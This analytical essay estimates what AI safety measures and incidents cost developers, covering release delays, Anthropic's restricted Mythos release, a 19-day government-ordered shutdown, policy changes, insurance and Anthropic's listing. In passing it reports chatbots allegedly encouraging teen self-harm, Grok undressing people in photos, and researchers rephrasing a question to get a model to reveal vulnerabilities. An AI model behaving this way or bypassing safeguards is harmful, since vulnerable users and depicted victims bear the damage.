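Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. If recent models brought in 80% of it, they earned about $13.6 billion over 92 days, or $147 million a day. The revenue lost to a delay is then

lost revenue = $147 million × share lost × days of delay

The share lost is the part of this revenue that Anthropic would have missed if it had sold only its older models. If customers had kept using those models and Anthropic had lost only a tenth of this revenue, a 60-day delay would have cost about $0.9 billion and a 90-day delay about $1.3 billion.

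| Share lost | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 10% | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 25% | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 50% | $2.2 billion | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion |

The tenth is an assumption, but the third-quarter slowdown is a rough check, because a developer whose models compare poorly with its rivals' is in much the same position as one whose next model is late. Anthropic's revenue grew by $1.4 billion less that quarter than in the one before, a shortfall equal to about a tenth of the revenue from recent models. Price cuts and the data retention rule probably caused some of the shortfall, which would make the share due to weaker models smaller. But growth might have sped up if Anthropic's models had stayed ahead, which would make that share larger.

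These sums are lost revenue, and the effect on profit depends on how much Anthropic saves when it sells less. Sacra calculated that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times the company's spending on computing and infrastructure. If every lost sale saved computing costs in that proportion, the $0.9 billion of lost revenue would mean about $0.4 billion of lost profit. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the spending includes training and Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether or not anyone uses it. With no saving, the profit lost to a 60-day delay would nearly equal the $974 million operating profit Anthropic made in the second quarter.

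The table also leaves out customers who never come back. A company that spends $10 million a year on Claude and moves to OpenAI during a 60-day delay costs Anthropic $1.6 million before the new model arrives, and $10 million a year afterwards. The loss would be larger if the company would otherwise have increased its spending, as Anthropic's existing customers did on average.

A delay reduces revenue more if it also pushes back every later model. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, so if growth was steady, revenue would have been about 22% lower 60 days earlier. If new models caused all of that growth, a developer permanently 60 days behind its own schedule would lose 22% of its revenue for as long as that growth continued, or $3.8 billion in a quarter like that one. This estimate is high because extra computing power and new sales staff also increase revenue.

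AI models increasingly help build their successors, which makes a permanent setback from a delay more likely. Claude could independently lead less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February and 26% in August, according to company figures reported by 新智元. A developer that waits two months to use its best model internally may also finish the next one later. Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate this cycle.

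Anthropic has disclosed only one delay, when it put off training for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. It has not said whether this delayed any release. If it had postponed a release by 30 days and lost a tenth of the revenue, the delay would have cost about $0.4 billion in sales.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations that could use the model to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic named Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and said more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software would also get access.

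The partners shared up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Sacra lists for Fable 5.1. High-priced sales to a few dozen buyers cannot replace sales to the whole market, and other customers had to wait about nine weeks, until June 9, for Fable 5. If the third quarter's proportions had also held in the second quarter, and a tenth of the revenue had been lost, the wait would have cost about $0.6 billion.

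The actual loss was probably smaller. That year, Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the quarter when it was withholding its most capable model. A shortage of computing power might also have kept it from serving a large and expensive model to everyone who wanted it. In that case, it gave up little by limiting access and could present a decision it would have had to make anyway as caution. Safety may still have been the deciding reason. Outsiders would need to know how much spare capacity Anthropic had in April to tell which reason mattered more.

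Limited access may even have helped sales. Quartz (2026) reported that Mythos Preview "generated significant interest in financial and government circles", and banks are among the customers Anthropic most wants. The partners also tried a product whose successors they could later buy. But no published figure shows how many partners then spent more, and a model that could find thousands of serious software flaws would have attracted attention however Anthropic sold it.

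With the next generation, Anthropic restricted only Mythos 5 and put Fable 5 on general sale. An accountant could buy the new model on the day it came out, and only people who needed its most dangerous skills had to go through vetting.

Vetting can also mean turning away paying customers. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than the 90-day delay in the example would cost. Anthropic would not necessarily lose the whole sum by enforcing its rules strictly, because it may not be able to find all of these customers and some might comply after a warning.

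### Staged releases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity in the same month as Glasswing. It trained a version of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer security requests and offered it to people and companies that had proved who they were and what they did. OpenAI said it was expanding this programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, far more than Anthropic let into Glasswing. Everyone else could still buy the ordinary GPT-5.4, so the restriction put little of OpenAI's revenue at risk.

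Delaying a release costs more now than it did when OpenAI developed GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. In the meantime, the company launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and gained a huge audience, because no rival was selling anything better. At the pace Tunguz describes, first place would now change hands about five times in seven months.

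Google lost far more by waiting. It announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't open a chatbot to the public until March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT appeared. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean had told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Google was therefore protecting its own business as well as the public, but the delay let ChatGPT become the chatbot people thought of first.

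Google recovered part of what it lost through its delay. Sacra reports that its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. Google could put Gemini into its search engine, office software and Android phones, which people already used. Anthropic has nothing comparable, so it could lose more from a delay of the same length.

### Nineteen days off the market

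On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to take both models offline for a reported 19 days. Media reports summarised by Roytburg traced the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found that they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and they took the finding to the White House.

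Anthropic could have lost at most about $385 million in direct sales during the 19 days without Fable. This estimate assumes that Fable would have accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue from its first day, which was its share of businesses' spending on Anthropic by late August, and uses the third quarter's average revenue of $184 million a day. If nine-tenths of Fable's customers had used other Claude models instead, the loss would have been about $39 million.

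Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious damage. Around the start of June, the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, even though its best model was unavailable for most of the last three weeks of the quarter. Anthropic had told investors to expect annualised revenue above $50 billion by the end of July, and Sacra estimates that it reached $65 billion that month.

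That is encouraging for developers considering a short delay, but it was an easy test. Customers had had only three days to try Fable, so few can have built anything that depended on it, and all the older Claude models stayed on sale. A withdrawal in October, after companies had moved important work to Fable, would have been much more disruptive, and even a short one might have persuaded some of them to keep a second supplier ready.

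The order may have had slower effects that would not show up in a quarter's revenue. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might gradually switch to models from their own countries. He also expected a "chilling effect" on research, since OpenAI might now hesitate to release a model if a similar order could cost it billions. That worry gives a developer a commercial reason to test longer before release, because a few weeks of testing cost less than a launch followed by a shutdown.

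More testing might not have prevented Fable's shutdown, though. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal in any model that can write secure code. If they were right, Anthropic could have found the behaviour in testing, judged it acceptable and still lost 19 days, because testing protects a developer from a shutdown only when the developer can know in advance what standard officials will use.

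### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally required the company to pause training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. The pause had no time limit and would have applied even if every competitor had carried on. Anthropic does not appear ever to have announced a pause under the policy. When its models approached a new level of danger in 2025, the company added safeguards and released the models.

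The version that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 dropped the unilateral promise. It separates what the company will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. Time reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan told the magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. The argument is that if a careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses the ability to do safety research on the most capable systems.

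Dropping the promise had a financial value even though nothing had triggered it. Suppose there was a 10% chance each year that Anthropic would have to pause alone for 90 days, and that it would lose a quarter of its revenue from recent models during the pause. Based on the table, the pause would cost $3.3 billion, so the promise had an expected cost of $330 million a year. The 10% figure is hypothetical, but the chance of a pause must have risen as models became more dangerous, and the potential loss rose with Anthropic's sales, so by early 2026 the promise was far more expensive to keep than when Anthropic made it.

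Critics replied that this is when a promise matters, because a commitment reassures nobody if a company drops it once it might hurt the business. Anthropic had used the earlier policy for more than two years as evidence that it was different. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, understood Anthropic's reasons but worried about the loss of clear thresholds. He told Time that without them, danger could build up slowly and never set off an alarm.

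Kaplan's argument is stronger about sales than about safety. A lone developer that stops would probably lose customers, as the table suggests. It is harder to say whether rivals would use the time to go faster, because nobody has tried stopping, and some economists expect a convincing commitment to slow rivals down. The critics' argument also has a weakness, because a promise stops protecting the public once keeping it bankrupts the company.

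In November, Anthropic added to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the new safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reported. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules. Investors who bought the shares therefore had notice that a safety policy could affect the business within months, though Anthropic did not put a figure on the effect.

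### Why a shared delay is cheaper

In this invented example, two developers each earn $100 million a day, and each has a better model ready. The new model would bring its developer $5 million a day from tasks that older models can't do. If only one developer has released its new model, that developer also takes $10 million a day from the other. The table compares a 60-day wait with immediate release by both.

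| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first waits | Loses $900 million | Gains $600 million |
| Both wait | Loses $300 million | Loses $300 million |

A developer that waits alone loses three times as much as it would if its rival also waited, because two-thirds of its loss is business that goes to the rival. When both wait, each loses only the new work, and customers may still bring much of that once the models are released. The winner-takes-all race model described earlier is an extreme case, in which waiting hurts a developer almost entirely because a rival might win.

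If developers all waited, their profits could even rise for a time. New models often come with price cuts, as they did on September 22, and a 60-day pause by every developer would delay some of those cuts. Customers would pay higher prices and use worse models in the meantime, and competition authorities would have good reason to scrutinize rivals that privately agreed to the pause. Developers that want a joint slowdown therefore have both a legal and a practical reason to ask the government to impose it.

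Developers would still have bills to pay during a delay. According to Sacra, Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion for computing power and other purchases in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $191 million a day. That is slightly more than its average daily revenue in the third quarter. The company is counting on rapid growth to cover these payments, so a delay that slowed growth across the industry would strain its finances even if it lost no customers to rivals.

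The industry slowed down informally for a while. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared August 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that there was no formal agreement. Without one, the lull ended in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and then OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on the same day.

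### Proposals for a joint slowdown

Several proposals would give such a pause a formal basis. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, and a standards body, first proposed by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, that would test models from the whole industry. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. It also reports a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum standard and treat self-improving AI as a separate catastrophic risk.

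Amodei's November 2026 proposal includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The wait applies to research, so a developer could keep selling its current models, and the loss would come later, when the next model arrived late. If a developer normally makes a large advance every four months and can do nothing useful during the wait, the interval would stretch to six or seven months. In practice, its staff and older models would keep working, so the slowdown would be smaller.

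OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on capability at the end of that month, according to The Next Web. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on December 4 that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. A developer that already gets most of its gains from reinforcement learning would lose little under such a limit, while one that depends on better text prediction would have to stop.

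David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The charge has some basis, because a leading company benefits if competitors are not allowed to overtake it. It can also spread the cost of audits and legal work over billions of dollars of sales, which a start-up cannot do. Established companies would also benefit if price cuts came later.

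Whether the leader gains depends on how the rule works. Under a fixed limit on capability, the leader loses its lead because it reaches the limit first and has to stop while the others catch up. If each developer instead serves a waiting period when it reaches the same level, everyone loses the same number of days and the order stays the same. Amodei's plan is closer to a waiting period, so it suits a company at the front better. But it would also slow the automated research that Anthropic told investors it needs to stay competitive, which is a large concession for a company that is only trying to protect its position.

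Either rule would cost American developers much more if Chinese developers did not follow it. Chinese models are only months behind, so a 90-day wait that applied only in the United States could use up much of the American lead. Customers abroad could buy whichever model was better. An American law could cover Chinese models sold in the United States, but it could not stop their developers from training new ones.

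## What harmful incidents have cost developers

A developer that delays a release can estimate the sales it loses, but it cannot observe the accidents it avoids. The best evidence about those accidents comes from developers whose safeguards failed or were missing. If accidents cost these developers a lot, constraints that prevent accidents may save at least as much money as they cost.

### Character.AI

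Character.AI runs an app on which people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or design their own. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Google rehired both founders in August 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology as part of a $2.7 billion deal (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

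In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after sexualised conversations with one of Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Other families also sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had died by suicide. Another lawsuit alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that killing one's parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

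Character.AI agreed to settle five cases in early 2026, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report. Google joined the settlement. The companies did not disclose the terms, so the amount they paid in compensation is unknown. Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings.

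Under pressure from the lawsuits and regulators, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers could still use other features. In a complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that one of these, Stories, let minors set up explicit and romantic scenarios between bots.

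Restricting chats for users under 18 probably cost Character.AI little revenue. The company had about 20 million monthly users at the time, and fewer than 10% said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. If minors supplied a tenth of revenue, losing that share would have cost about $0.5 million in the company's best month. Many children lie about their age, so their true share of users was probably higher, but they are less likely to pay for a subscription. A year later, state attorneys general still put monthly users above 20 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

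Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The financial figures he gave the court, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), suggest that the operational problems came first.

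In 2024 the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing power. Its subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and it only launched advertising in the app in mid-2025. It was therefore short by about $11 million a month before paying its staff, and for most of 2024 no family had sued it.

Character.AI had cut its costs by 2026 but was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Computing and staff cost an average of $9.5 million a month from January to August, and monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Without any legal bills, the company would still have lost an average of at least $4.2 million a month. Legal costs can explain at most about half of the loss, and probably less, because the company had other expenses. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court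 its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

The lawsuits may have done more damage to Character.ai by deterring investors. OpenAI and Anthropic also spent heavily for years and survived by raising more money. Demand for companion apps was strong. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that the apps took in $150 million through mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. But investors also had ordinary business reasons to stay away, because Character.ai's founders had returned to Google and the company had stopped developing its own foundation models.

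| Date | Transaction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Investors buy shares | Company valued at $1 billion |
| August 2024 | Google rehires the founders and licenses technology | $2.7 billion |
| November 2026 | Opening bid for the app, brand and models | $10 million in cash |
| December 2026 | Winning bid for the same business | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |
| December 2026 | Disney licenses intellectual property and buys certain legal claims | $20 million |

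The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed the day before Character.AI accepted its opening bid, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion of the final bid, which covers 21 million user accounts, at $24.7 million. Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), lists the accounts of under-18s as excluded from the sale. The court was due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8.

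The two deals total about $52 million, or 5% of the 2023 valuation. The other 95% should not be counted as a cost of unsafe chatbots, because Google had hired away the founders two months before the first family sued. Google's money also bought out the early investors, according to news reports at the time. The people who led and financed the company while Setzer was using its chatbots had therefore been paid before the legal costs arrived, so those costs gave them little reason to be careful.

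### The sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs. The victims included children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. That figure is an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

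Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 but restored access within about three weeks. The European Commission, California's attorney general and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened investigations. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). If X had revenue of $3 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

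No regulator appears to have announced a large fine for Grok's sexualised images by early December. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then promised to stop Grok from undressing real people. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the service.

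The scandal didn't stop xAI from raising money or winning government work. The company announced a $20 billion funding round in the first week of January, while the images were spreading. The following week, Hegseth said the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. In February SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, and American businesses' use of xAI's products grew quickly later in the year. A few weeks after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon cut off Anthropic for insisting on two restrictions.

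xAI might have grown faster without the scandal, since some companies may have quietly ruled out Grok. But the victims were mostly not xAI's customers, and a software company that buys Grok to write code loses nothing when a stranger misuses the image generator. Missing safeguards of this kind cost a developer money mainly through the law, and the law has been slow. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect only in December 2026, according to Vergnolle, almost a year after the images spread.

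### Incidents that did little commercial damage

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. In the next quarter, Anthropic earned more than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic had detected the hacking itself, so some buyers may have taken the announcement as evidence of good monitoring.

OpenAI's sales also kept growing after families sued it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", which OpenAI disputes. ChatGPT gained more than 200 million weekly users in the first eight months of 2026. OpenAI could still face large damages, but it has far more money to pay them than Character.AI had.

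Customers often bear the cost of a model's mistakes. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for an A$440,000 report that contained invented references. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, but Deloitte lost the money and suffered the embarrassment.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue that year, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded. This is the largest known payment by a frontier developer for past conduct, and it did not involve dangerous behaviour by a model. American copyright law sets damages for each work, and the authors could identify which books Anthropic had taken. Victims of cyberattacks or fake images usually have no set damages to claim and cannot as easily link their harm to a developer's conduct.

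Customers may also stay after an accident because leaving is difficult. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, but CrowdStrike still reported keeping about 97% of its subscription business. A company could more easily drop a chatbot it uses for occasional drafting than security software installed on every computer.

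A harmful incident can cost a developer more if it needs a licence to operate. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped operating its cars nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. General Motors cited cost and competition, but without the permits Cruise could not earn fares in its most important market.

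### Measuring the effect on share prices

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Researchers use past prices to predict what the shares would have done without the news, then subtract that prediction from what happened. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot contained a factual error, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% on a day when the American market fell 1.1%. If Alphabet normally moves in line with the market:

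expected return = −1.1%
abnormal return = −7.7% − (−1.1%) = −6.6%

Alphabet lost about $90 billion in market value after its AI gave a wrong answer. But Microsoft had just announced an AI search engine, and a Google presentation on the same day disappointed investors. Most of the loss probably reflected fear that Google was falling behind rather than the error itself. By May the shares were above their price before the fall.

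There is no body of research on the financial effects of AI incidents comparable to the one on data breaches. Most frontier developers were not publicly traded when their incidents happened, and the large companies that were, such as Alphabet, sell so much else that the effect of an AI incident on their share price is hard to detect.

Early research on data breaches found substantial losses. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) examined 66 incidents between 1996 and 2001 and found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. Security companies' shares rose by 1.4% over the same period, presumably because investors expected businesses to buy more protection.

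Later studies found smaller effects. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) examined 79 breaches and found a loss of about 0.6%, which was no longer statistically significant after a few days. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) covered more than 800 breaches and found an average loss below 0.3%. It also found little evidence of lasting damage to the typical company's performance, and concluded that companies had no strong financial reason to spend more on security.

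A few breaches have cost far more than these averages. After the credit bureau Equifax revealed in 2017 that hackers had taken records on more than 140 million people, its shares lost about a third of their value in just over a week and took nearly two years to recover. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that when attacks exposed customers' financial information, shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of dealing with the attacks.

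If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a typical incident will cost a developer little, and most of the financial return on prevention will come from avoiding rare disasters.

### What insurers cover and what they require

Insurers could give developers a more regular reason to be careful by charging them according to risk. Tomei and colleagues describe how this works in cyber insurance, where insurers reduce premiums for companies with good security and refuse to cover some companies with inadequate security. A careful company then saves money every year, including years when carelessness would not have caused an accident.

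Many insurers have started by refusing to cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. These exclusions apply mainly to businesses that use AI, which may then ask their suppliers for more protection.

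Other insurers sell policies that depend on testing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and examines each model before setting a price. Armilla, a start-up that sells policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, also assesses a model first and can pay if the model later performs much worse than it did at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance alongside the certificate. For small developers, such a policy may be worth more as reassurance to buyers than as protection against loss.

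No insurer appears to have published a discount for safer frontier models, and any discount would probably be too small to influence a large developer. If a developer paid $15 million a year for $300 million of cover, a 20% discount for better safeguards would save it $3 million a year. Anthropic's revenue averaged $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up that pays $200,000 for insurance, however, might change its product to save $40,000.

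Insurers also lack the long accident records needed to set an accurate discount, and AI models are hard to inspect. Tomei and colleagues add that many companies depend on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses across whole industries at once. Many simultaneous claims are much harder for an insurer to survive than a single claim.

Catastrophe bonds could spread part of that risk. Investors in these bonds earn interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Tomei and colleagues expect a large AI incident might create a market for such bonds. However, bonds with a simple trigger, such as a certain number of hours offline, may pay out far more or less than the actual losses.

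### Harm too large to pay for

The insurance available to developers is smallest relative to the harms they fear most. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Either amount would be tiny compared with the losses from a major attack on a country's power grid. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and this comparison makes the warning plausible.

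A developer that cannot insure itself against a catastrophe would still have a strong reason to prevent one if it had to pay for all of the harm. But it can't pay more than it owns. If a safeguard reduces the chance of a disaster by Δp, the disaster would do H of harm and the developer has assets of A, then

benefit to society = Δp × H
benefit to the developer = Δp × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could cause a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth $5 billion a year to society but $0.5 billion to the developer, which can't lose more than it is worth. If the safeguard costs $2 billion a year, a developer that cares only about profit will not buy it, even if courts are certain to hold the developer responsible. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the term for people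 too poor to be worth suing.

The problem is worse for a small developer. One worth $1 billion would gain only $5 million a year from the same safeguard. Character.AI is a much milder case, but it entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It attracted bids of about $52 million, and anyone who now wins a case against it may have to share what remains with its other creditors. The families who settled could also sue Google.

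American law deals with the same problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, to pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. Because every operator would have to pay for one operator's mistake, each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar fund for AI would give developers a financial interest in their rivals' safeguards, although $16 billion would be far too little to cover the disaster in the example.

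Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger harm. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money, since it could never pay for the catastrophe itself. Courts would have to estimate how close the incident came to catastrophe, and developers would have a reason to hide near misses from outside auditors.

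## What stock-market listings change

When a developer's shares trade on a stock exchange, an accident, a postponed model or a weak quarter can cost its owners billions of dollars the same day. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, five months after xAI's owner, SpaceX. OpenAI plans to list too. A listing changes how much money a developer can raise, who can sue it, and how much its staff stand to lose from a safety decision.

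### How a listing alters incentives

American listed companies have long reported their results every quarter. If a 60-day delay cost Anthropic about $0.9 billion in sales, as in the earlier estimate, investors would see the loss within a report or two, but they would never see the accident the extra testing prevented. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 finance executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), and 78% said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

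Research on workplace injuries suggests that this pressure can affect safety. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found more injuries at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity firms bought listed American companies. Other changes by the new owners, such as replacing old equipment, may explain part of that fall, and findings about workplace injuries may not apply to AI developers. Still, these are among the few studies that measure how stock-market pressure affects safety.

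A listing also makes some false statements expensive. Investors who bought shares in an offering can sue over an important error or omission in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Their damages depend on how far the share price has fallen since the offering. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, and the price later dropped briefly to $73.85. If every buyer had sold at that price because of a false statement, Anthropic could have owed them about $9 billion. For statements made after the offering, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Regulators can also act. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle US charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft.

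Employees who hold shares bear part of the cost of caution. An engineer with $5 million in Anthropic shares loses $500,000 if news of a delay lowers the price by 10%. But once staff can sell their shares, an engineer who objects to a release can afford to resign. Each founder has much more at stake, with about 240 million shares worth $20 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which weakens their personal incentive to protect the share price, although a founder may care just as much about how much a charity receives.

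Access to capital can work for or against safety. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, nearly twice what it has committed to spend on purchases over the next twelve months. A developer with that much cash can survive a long delay. But Mowshowitz put its total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, so Anthropic needs either very fast growth or more money from investors who expect that growth.

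### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18. It sold 980 million shares, having planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 each, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). The offering raised $81 billion, part of which went to selling shareholders, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (2026).

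The first-day prices below come from *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The second-day price comes from *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026), and the November 24 close comes from Faisal. The last three prices come from *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) and *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026).

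| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | Just over $97 | +17% |
| November 20, during trading | About $86 | +4% |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| Lowest point that week | $73.85 | −11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| Latest close reported on December 3 | $119.68 | +44% |

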